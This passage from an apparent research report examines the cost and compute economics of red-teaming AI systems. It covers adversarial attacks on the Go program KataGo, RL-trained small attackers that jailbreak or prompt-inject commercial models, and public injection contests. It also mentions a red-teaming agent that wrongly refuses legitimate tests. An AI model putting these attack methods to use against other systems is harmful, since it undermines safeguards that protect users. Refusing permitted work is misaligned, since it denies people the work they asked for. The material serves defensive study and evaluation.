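Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to close the gap. They tested later versions of KataGo with more of this defensive training, ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other, and built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network. New attackers beat all three:

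| Target | Positions searched per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the target's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | Under 5% | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 4,096 | Under 5% | 4% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

The program with the different network lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the ring attack. The defences did have some effect, as the table shows. An attacker trained with little compute usually beat the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but almost never won when it searched 4,096. Beating the defender at deeper search took an attacker with much more training. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one known attack took much less compute than finding it. In their nine rounds, training the attackers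 took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

### Why one flaw can be cheap to find

An attacker needs only one kind of position that KataGo misjudges and a reliable way to reach it, while KataGo has to respond well in every position an opponent can bring about. The attacker can play everything else badly, so it doesn't need most of what KataGo learned with its training compute.

The attacker also trains last. KataGo's weights were fixed while the attacker trained, so the attacker could learn about the same opponent in every game, and KataGo could not adapt when the attacker found a weakness. KataGo itself had trained mainly by playing against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is the source of the flaw, because a player that mostly plays an opponent with the same blind spots has little chance to discover them.

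*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) expresses part of this argument mathematically. A defender divides a fixed amount of protection c equally among the S combinations of skills that an attacker might use, so each combination gets c/S. With 100 units of protection, each combination gets 10 units if there are 10 combinations, but only 0.1 if there are 1,000. The model shows why a wide range of possible attacks favours the attacker, but it assumes that protecting against one combination does little to protect against the others. If defensive training generalises well, the attacker's advantage shrinks.

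It is uncertain how far this carries over from Go to language models. Language offers far more possible inputs than a Go board, which should help attackers. But the Go researchers could play as many games as their machines allowed against an unchanging copy of their target, and the rules determined exactly who had won. Someone testing a commercial model pays for each query and often relies on an imperfect judge of whether an attack worked, and the developer may update the model partway through. Training small attackers against stronger language models is at least feasible. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes attackers with 7 to 14 billion weights trained against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and reports that training against a relatively strong target produced attacks that worked better on other models.

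The savings in compute also depend on the attacker needing only one flaw. Wang and colleagues used about 109 times as much compute to train their second Go attacker as their first, partly because they had blocked the easy trick and partly because they wanted to beat KataGo when it used search. A developer that wants to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible has to keep using compute to find the next one. This helps explain why GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to produce many kinds of attack on many targets, needed so much more training than an attacker with a single trick would.

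### When both sides spend more

If attackers and defenders both get more compute, the outcome depends on how much each gains from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured this mainly on classifiers, models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and not spam. A successful attack on a classifier is easy to detect because the label changes. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. Most attacks added a short string to the text and adjusted it step by step. The defence was adversarial training, in which the researchers repeatedly attacked the model and trained it on the results.

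At first, a small amount of adversarial training greatly reduced attack success. In the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% as much compute as the model's original training succeeded on about half of the test cases. After adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as the original training, the same attack succeeded on fewer than 10%.

As both sides continued to spend, attackers gained more. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow this relation:

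attack compute needed for a fixed success rate ∝ (defence compute)^s, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for example, an attacker would only need to double its compute to keep the same success rate against a defender that quadrupled its own. The exponent was below 1 at every model size tested, so attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. But larger models favoured the defender more, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues, though this extrapolates from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

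*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data from the same experiments, with results that look better for defenders. The compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew in proportion to model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defensive compute (10^0.60), but ten times as much compute for its original training. Defensive compute fell from about 0.3% of original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

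The two findings are compatible because Canale's attacker had a fixed budget and used the same type of attack that the models had trained against. This is the easy case for a defender, as it was in Go. Howe and colleagues tested a harder case by moving the attack string from the end of the text to the beginning, and the resistance did not transfer reliably at any model size. Nasr and colleagues found similar failures when they adapted their attacks to 12 published defences.

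Results are more mixed for chat models than for classifiers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Attacking the larger model took 20 times as many operations with a method that uses the target's weights to optimise an attack string. Most of that increase comes from running a target 14 times as large, since this method runs the target more than a hundred times at each step. With ready-made templates, which need no optimisation, attacking the larger model took only 2.8 times as many operations. A larger model is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who has a working method that needs little compute.

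More training did not always make the target model harder to attack either. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed the open model Tulu 3 through its post-training. Template attacks succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after the first stage and on 90% after two further stages, though the model was still much harder to break than before any post-training. A model can therefore improve in general while becoming easier to attack, which a curve based on exam scores would not show.

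Defenders can also use inference compute. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that longer reasoning helps most when training has already made the model fairly robust, so it cannot replace defensive training. More search also gave KataGo only limited protection. It lost 72% of 50 games to the ring attack even when it searched ten million positions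 per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

### When does an attacker have to match its target?

If testers can only prompt a general model to attack the target and have a few dozen attempts, their success depends heavily on how capable that model is relative to the target. The attacking model can be somewhat weaker, particularly if the target has had only light safety training, but not far weaker. These testers need a better attacking model each time the targets improve, and they can get one at little cost only while developers keep releasing strong open models.

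Testers have much less need to match the target if they can train an attacker against a fixed version of it, score the results reliably and make a very large number of queries. If they need only one working attack, an attacker that is poor at everything else may be enough, and training it may take only a fraction of the target's training compute. The evidence for this is very strong in Go but still indirect for language models, because none of these studies tests a small trained attacker against a current frontier model and measures the compute used on both sides.

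The advantage also depends on whether the attacker or the defender adapts last. A defender can train against a known attack with little effort, and the attacker then has to develop a new one. An attack that testers publish will therefore probably stop working soon.

A small specialist attacker can disprove a developer's claim that a product is secure, but supporting the claim takes a wide search by attackers that combine general capability, specialised training and inference compute.

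## What can outside researchers build on small budgets?

Small language models can learn to break much larger ones. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used reinforcement learning to train small open-weight attackers (models whose weights anyone can download) on 48 high-risk tasks. It reported success rates against three of that year's leading commercial models: 78% for GPT-5-main, 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result resembles one in Go, where attackers that lose to amateurs beat a superhuman program. Whether this method helps outside testers today depends on what the training costs and whether small attackers still succeed against newer models that developers have hardened using their own large attackers.

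### Training an attacker in hours or days

Training can take as little as an afternoon. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its intent, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model with 7 billion parameters then labels the exchange. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

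Liu and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and each experiment took two to four hours on four H200 chips, or at most 16 chip-hours. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours, and the A100 is an older, slower chip. The small runs still reproduced an effect that Wallace and colleagues saw in training GPT-Red. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted a safer defender, though, so their results are limited evidence of how such an attacker would do against a commercial model.

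In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) set out to train an attacker that could pursue any goal given in plain language, including goals absent from its training. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights and its safety training intact. A much larger model wrote example requests and a scoring rubric for each goal, which produced 36,220 training prompts. The researchers trained the attacker on one machine with eight H100 chips and ran the judge on a second such machine. Each pass through the data took about 15 hours and the best version needed three, so the run used roughly 720 chip-hours (16 × 15 × 3). At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $2,200, not counting failed runs, data preparation or salaries.

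The attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on the goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On new goals, its success rate was 29%, compared with 21% before training. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the familiar goals, while pattern-matching code judged the new ones and missed some of the targets' malware. Success on some new goals peaked before the third training pass, which suggests that further training made the attacker overfit to the familiar goals. Padmakumar and colleagues tested it only on two small open models and ran each experiment once, citing a shortage of compute even at NVIDIA. A few thousand dollars can therefore produce a good attacker for goals that the tester can name in advance, but the evidence that it works on goals that come up later is much weaker.

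Training an attacker also saves queries later, which matters to a tester who pays for each one. *David vs. Goliath* (February 2026) describes an attacker that succeeded on 67% of very hard tasks it had not trained on, compared with a baseline of 1.7%, against a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The same attacker had a 56% success rate against Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it had not trained against.

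### Prompting a ready-made model

Some testers don't train a model at all. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four off-the-shelf reasoning models try to jailbreak nine widely used models through conversation. They concluded that jailbreaking had become inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent, built at the security company Dreadnode, that automates much of the tester's work. The agent takes a goal in plain language, chooses among more than 45 attack methods, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. In a case study, an operator gave it 68 goals involving harmful or biased content to test Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. Another open model, Kimi K2, wrote and judged the attacks. The agent ran 674 attacks,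 totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

Dheekonda and colleagues' results support a lower attack success rate than the 85% they report. Of 674 attacks, they list 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, so at least 152 of the findings must come from replies that they count as refusals.

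The choice of target is a bigger problem. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that 85% on a mid-size open model from April 2025 is weak evidence about current frontier systems. Dheekonda told the outlet that skilled people still outperform the agent at long-horizon reasoning and on new kinds of target, and nobody has formally compared the two. The agent also sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model misclassifies the request as harmful.

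The study is better evidence that the agent saves labour than that its attacks are strong. That saving could matter a great deal to a small team, since Ofcom estimates that one modest exercise takes 143 person-days. But as the 152 refusals show, someone has to check the hundreds of findings that the agent produces in an afternoon.

### Paying people instead of buying compute

Public contests use people instead of compute to find attacks. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest on indirect prompt injection, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. OpenAI later replicated it to test GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people took part over three weeks. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated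 a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also hid it.

The contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13. Robustness had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with general ability, as measured by a science exam, and seemed to depend more on the developer's training.

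The $40,000 prize pool comes to 15 cents per attempt, or about $4.60 per successful attack. These figures exclude the costs of the platform, the organisers' staff and running the targets. They also depend on nearly free labour, since the pool averages $86 per contestant. Nasr and colleagues ran another contest for their study of published defences, with $14,600 in prizes for the top seven contestants and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

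A contest can bring in a few exceptional attackers whom a small organisation would struggle to find or hire. One contestant wrote a template that, with minor changes, produced 63 of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for further study. The template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Attacks that broke the most robust models were the most likely to work on others. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, those that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester with a small budget may therefore learn more from a few successes against a robust model than from many against a weak one.

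The contestants had some advantages over real adversaries. They could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But that bound applies only to people like these contestants, and GPT-Red did far better in OpenAI's replica.

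Contests have since become a regular form of testing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier one that ran for a month in spring 2025 and covered 22 models, including some then unreleased. The prompt injection contest has returned five times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as they run in real products.

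### Do small attackers still work on hardened models?

Most of these successes were against models from 2025 or earlier, and attacking has become harder. In December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model could still be jailbroken. But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) also reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The GPT-5.6 family was later trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it is a better test of whether small budgets are still enough.

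Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran that test from two American universities in *Climbing the Hill*. Their attacker started as an open Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They saw only the targets' replies, through the developers' paid public interfaces. They used AgentDyn, a public collection of 560 prompt injection cases.

Two existing training methods failed completely against GPT-5.6, with no successes at all. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same case and strengthens whatever set the successful ones apart. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. For K attempts that each succeed with probability s, the chance of getting a useful mixture of successes and failures is:

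1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten attempts per group and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each, only about one group in a thousand is useful. With a 2% chance, almost one in five is. A small attacker can therefore start out weak, as long as it succeeds occasionally.

Yin and colleagues got it to that point by training it on a series of increasingly robust models: GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. The choice of steps mattered a great deal. When they started with the older GPT-4o mini instead, the attacker broke only 1.4% of cases against Luna. The full series gave these results, including some for models on which the attacker had never trained:

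| Target | Attacker trained on it? | Successful attempts | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The success rates against Luna and Terra are far above the roughly 3% of queries that worked for GPT-Red. The two tests count different things, so the size of the gap means little. The higher rates are less surprising given that the university attacker, unlike GPT-Red, trained against the finished models. Hardening a model against one large attacker evidently did not protect it from a much smaller, later one.

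The trained attacker is also a useful starting point for attacking other models. It broke 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 within ten attempts without any practice on that model, and 82.3% after further training. The further-trained attacker broke 73.9% of cases against the newer Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta had reported better resistance to prompt injection. Raising Terra's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its failure rate only slightly, from 48.4% of cases to 43.6%.

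These rates may not reflect the risk to ordinary users. The attacker had the user's exact request, which a real adversary often would not. Some of its goals were mild, such as getting an agent to post a compliment on someone else's software project, and a model may be less likely to comply with a request to send out a password. The attacker also trained on the 180 cases involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, and usually did better on those than on the shopping and daily-life cases. But without further training, it also succeeded in 29.9% of cases against Terra in a second collection, AgentDojo.

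*ConArtist* (2026), which tests an automated attacker against agents that operate a computer, reports success rates of 21% against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Both rates are well above those of the strongest earlier methods in the same tests, but far below those Transluce reported for 2025 models.

Attacks built on small budgets therefore still work against recent models, at least the cheaper ones. There is less evidence that they work against the most capable models, because Yin and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and their attacker rarely broke Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models.

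### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A successful attack proves a flaw even when the attacker is weak, and Transluce has built a method on this. According to its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trains attackers to draw out rare behaviours and uses the results to set a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows them. Failed attacks don't set an upper bound.

Failed attacks can be misleading. At a stage in training when it had practised only on GPT-5 nano, the university attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the probability of 1,800 failures would be (1 − p)^1,800, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.17%. A tester could therefore have reported with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 600 would succeed. That would have been a fair estimate for this attacker, but it would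 have greatly understated Terra's vulnerability. With more training, an attacker of the same size succeeded in 29% of attempts on the same cases.

Contests have a similar limitation. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off by the end. But the number of successful attacks does not measure how many separate flaws were found, because contestants reused attacks and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. If the curve had flattened, that might have meant only that these contestants had run out of ideas.

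Showing that no flaw remains would take an argument that covers every possible attack. Liu and colleagues prove such a result for an idealised version of their self-play game. They assume training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium. Every reply at equilibrium must therefore be safe.

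The proof does not show that training will reach this point, and "safe" means only that the judge accepts the reply. In practice, the defenders remained far from that point. After self-play, an automated multi-turn attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%.

Small budgets also limit what researchers can learn from a failed attack. Sol costs considerably more to query than Terra, and Yin and colleagues could not afford to train an attacker against it. They could only test Sol with the attacker trained on Terra, which broke 16.7% of the GitHub cases within ten attempts and about 3% of the others. Sol may be more robust, or it may look that way because the attacker never trained on it. Terra had looked even safer before the attacker trained on it, when the attacker broke 6.1% of the GitHub cases. After training, it broke 58.3%.

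## What does outside testing cost, and who can afford it?

Nearly every outside tester faces query prices like those that kept the university team from training against GPT-5.6 Sol, because even testers who never train anything must pay to run someone else's model. An attacker on the scale of GPT-Red also requires millions of hours of computing time.

### Cheaper answers, more expensive tests

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, which covered science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. More efficient algorithms account for roughly a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and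 competition between providers account for much of the rest.

Yet the price of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models are larger and produce much more reasoning before they answer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the total cost still rises tenfold.

Last year's performance at this year's lower price is enough for most users, but usually not for safety testers, who want to know how the newest model behaves.

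Gundlach and colleagues found that a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, cost thousands of dollars for some models. They also cite a team that spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on long documents, and OpenAI, which spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. They conclude that independent and academic benchmarking is prohibitively expensive. That conclusion is stronger than their data support, since the average price of a SWE-bench run stayed roughly flat and many research grants could cover a few thousand dollars. The cost becomes a serious obstacle when a study needs many models, several benchmarks and repeated runs.

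Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, estimated what such a multiplication comes to. They had gathered published results for about 230,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and worked out the price of running them all again:

1. They assumed 1,000 questions per run, with 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer. That makes 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.
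2. A language model acting as judge adds 60%, for a total of 160,000 and 32,000.
3. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a run costs $0.48 + $0.48 = $0.96.
4. All 230,000 runs cost about $221,000.

With a more expensive model, at $5 and $25 per million tokens, the total is $368,000. With a very cheap model and no judge, it is about $4,000, which Batzner and colleagues consider unrealistic.

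Even the higher totals underestimate the cost of testing current models, because an answer of 20 tokens leaves no room for reasoning. The estimate also leaves out repeated runs and all tests of agents, though the same database contains some prices for agents. One run of CocoaBench, a benchmark of general agent tasks, cost between $111 and $342, depending on the model and the software around it. One run of CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research, cost between $68 and $412. At $68 each, all 230,000 runs would cost almost $16 million.

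Newer models don't always cost more to test. On CORE-Bench Hard, with the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% and cost $332, while the later Opus 4.5 scored 78% and cost $87.

Adversarial testing costs even more because the attacker makes many attempts. A CocoaBench task cost $0.70 to $2.30 on average. Ofcom's fictional exercise used 10,000 prompts, and at those prices 10,000 attempts would cost $7,000 to $23,000 just to run the target model. Training an attacker takes many more attempts. If it tried 20 drafts on the target before each final version, 100,000 scored attacks would require 2.1 million runs, which would cost about $1.5 million at $0.70 each. Outside testers pay the list price for these runs, while a developer that trains an attacker against its own models pays only its own computing costs.

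### When the test material is expensive

Some tests need material that costs more than the computing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a client asked the testing company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

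A benchmark with 20 of these flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. The flaws would also become much less useful for testing once someone published or fixed them. One leading developer dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

The price comes from one executive and applies to an unusually demanding kind of test. Environments for prompt injection can cost far less, because language models can write part of the material. But strong models already tend to handle cheap material well. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", because people learn little about any model from a test on which every model scores 95%.

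### How much compute do testers and developers use?

Independent evaluators rarely publish their computing bills, but a theft gives some idea of the scale. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI agents, used to access one developer's public models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. The developer had given METR the credits for free.

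METR (2026) explains that its staff were used to evaluations that use many tokens and produce many spurious error messages. Its dashboard also did not show everyone when requests were hitting usage limits, and its free credits had no spending cap. The $600,000 covers only what the thieves used, so it is not a measure of METR's normal usage. Still, an organisation that normally used little, or paid its own bill, would probably have noticed the theft much sooner.

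OpenAI's own staff use AI on a similar scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, the stolen credits would last one researcher 250 days, about a working year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day, which would use up the same credits in 26 days. These amounts cover the use of finished models as coding and research assistants and exclude training runs.

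A university has to weigh such sums against salaries. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral AI researcher earns about $50,000 a year. At list price, a year of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher costs as much as the salaries of 12 such postdocs. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but a university without free credits has to pay close to list price.

### What would a run the size of GPT-Red's cost?

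Wallace and colleagues do not report how many operations GPT-Red's training took, so any price depends on a guess about the size of the run. A reasonable middle value is 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe GPT-4 as probably the first model whose entire training exceeded that number.

Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and rents for $2 an hour:

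1. 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds.
2. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 7 million chip-hours.
3. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million.

About 3,200 H100s could finish the run in three months. The table also shows how long it would take on 256 older A100 chips, again at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Assumed size of the run (operations) | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 256 A100s |
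|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | $1.4 million | 1 year |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 10 years |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 99 years |

The other assumptions matter less than the size of the run, but they can still change the result severalfold. Each price rises by half at $3 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for NVIDIA's small attacker. Much of the time in reinforcement learning also goes to generating text, which usually uses less of the chips' capacity than updating weights does. If the chips reached only 10% of their maximum speed, the middle estimate would be $56 million.

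The table covers one successful run. It leaves out GPT-Red's precursors, the cost of making GPT-5.5, and the failed experiments that an outside group would also have to pay for.

Even so, the middle estimate is almost 10,000 times the 720 chip-hours that NVIDIA's researchers used for their best attacker. The true ratio could be a thousand or a hundred thousand, but an ordinary research grant would not cover a run the size of GPT-Red's under any plausible estimate.

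### Who has the chips?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has offered AI safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. Many of them could not otherwise run large models. By September 2025, the center was accepting new outside applications only from researchers who already held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

The cluster has supported influential work. One group used it to show that software could automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another used it to remove nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2 on a budget of a few hundred dollars.

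The CAIS cluster could also run some of the tests OpenAI does before a release. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took the equivalent of 700,000 A100 hours, which the whole cluster could supply in just under four months. But CAIS lists users at a dozen or more universities, and an equal split would leave each university with roughly 20 chips. A ten-year run for a single attacker would be impractical because the target model would be obsolete long before the run ended.

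Universities otherwise combine whatever money and computing credits they can find. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of funding and credits. Non-profit evaluators such as METR may have very large credits for running a developer's models, but those credits don't necessarily come with chips for training an attacker model.

The shortage is worse in countries without local AI compute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Testers there also pay in US dollars, so a falling local currency raises their costs. Many African languages also cost more to process for the same useful output.

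### Who controls the resources?

Adan and colleagues argue that testers need control over their resources as well as enough of them. Their framework, PAAI, covers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the compute, data, funding and access to models. Access covers the terms on which testers get these resources and how long they have them. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the setting where people will use the model. Independence means that testers can choose their targets, publish their findings and repeat their tests without anyone else's approval.

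Combining the two parts of power gives four arrangements:

| Who designs the test? | Who controls the resources? | Name in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | The tester, at least partly | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI in Uganda, using chips paid for by a grant |
| The tester | Others | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and ran on companies' credits |
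| Others | The tester | Execution without design | The EU AI Office in a joint test of AI agents |
| Others, wholly or mostly | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in the same joint test |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only Sunbird and a South African university project, which used its own computers and cloud services it paid for, reached a high level of independence. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on credits from companies reached a partial level at best, since the companies could withdraw them.

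This result follows partly from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control and a company's credits as only partly under it, although a funder can decline to renew a grant. The individual cases are more informative than the overall pattern.

Several of these projects show that chips were not always the scarce resource. Sunbird's study used about 20 chip-hours. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who trained their model on a single consumer graphics card. Ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the published study records no African role in its design or analysis, and a larger computing budget for the hospitals would not have changed that.

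Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, to check whether the pattern was specific to poorer countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Of the network's ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no record of running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so national income alone cannot explain the division of work. The published reports don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

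Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge, and did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring. A cheap judge that works in English may leave testers working in other languages with more results to check by hand.

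### Will cheaper compute close the gap?

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, more people can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Everyone, including the developers who already spend the most, also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

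A small calculation shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a developer spends $14 million on an attacker and a university group spends $20,000, and that each dollar buys three times as much effective training every year. The developer spends 700 times as much. The group will match today's $14 million attacker after

ln(700) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 6 years.

By then, the developer's $14 million will buy an attacker that would cost $9.8 billion at today's efficiency. The group will be able to afford the attacker that $14 million buys today, but the developer will still have 700 times as much effective compute.

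For many uses of AI, matching the performance that leaders reached earlier is enough. A program that reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy gains little from further training. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and expect leaders to gradually lose their advantage in uses that have one. But in zero-sum competition, where the value comes entirely from beating an opponent, even a small lead can remain useful.

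Adversarial testing has elements of both. Attackers tend to fail more often as targets improve, so an attacker that matches GPT-Red six years late may be weak against the models of that time. But on some tests, such as the easier scenarios where GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red, a stronger attacker appears to stop helping beyond a certain point. Finding a single flaw can also take relatively little compute. Falling prices will help outsiders more with routine checks and proving that a flaw exists than with hard cases or showing that no serious flaw remains.

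The model assumes, for simplicity, that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that everyone uses only models they have trained themselves. In fact, leading developers have increased their spending and can keep efficient methods secret, which widens the gap. Outsiders can narrow it by downloading open models that cost other companies far more than $20,000 to train. The university attacker that broke Terra was built from one of these open models. For outside testers, the continued release of strong open models may matter as much as the price of chips.

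### Is the main shortage chips, staff, environments or access?

The main limits on testing released products are usually money to run the target and people to do the work. The chips needed to train a small attacker cost little by comparison. NVIDIA's 720 chip-hours would cost about $1,440 at $2 an hour, less than OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day.

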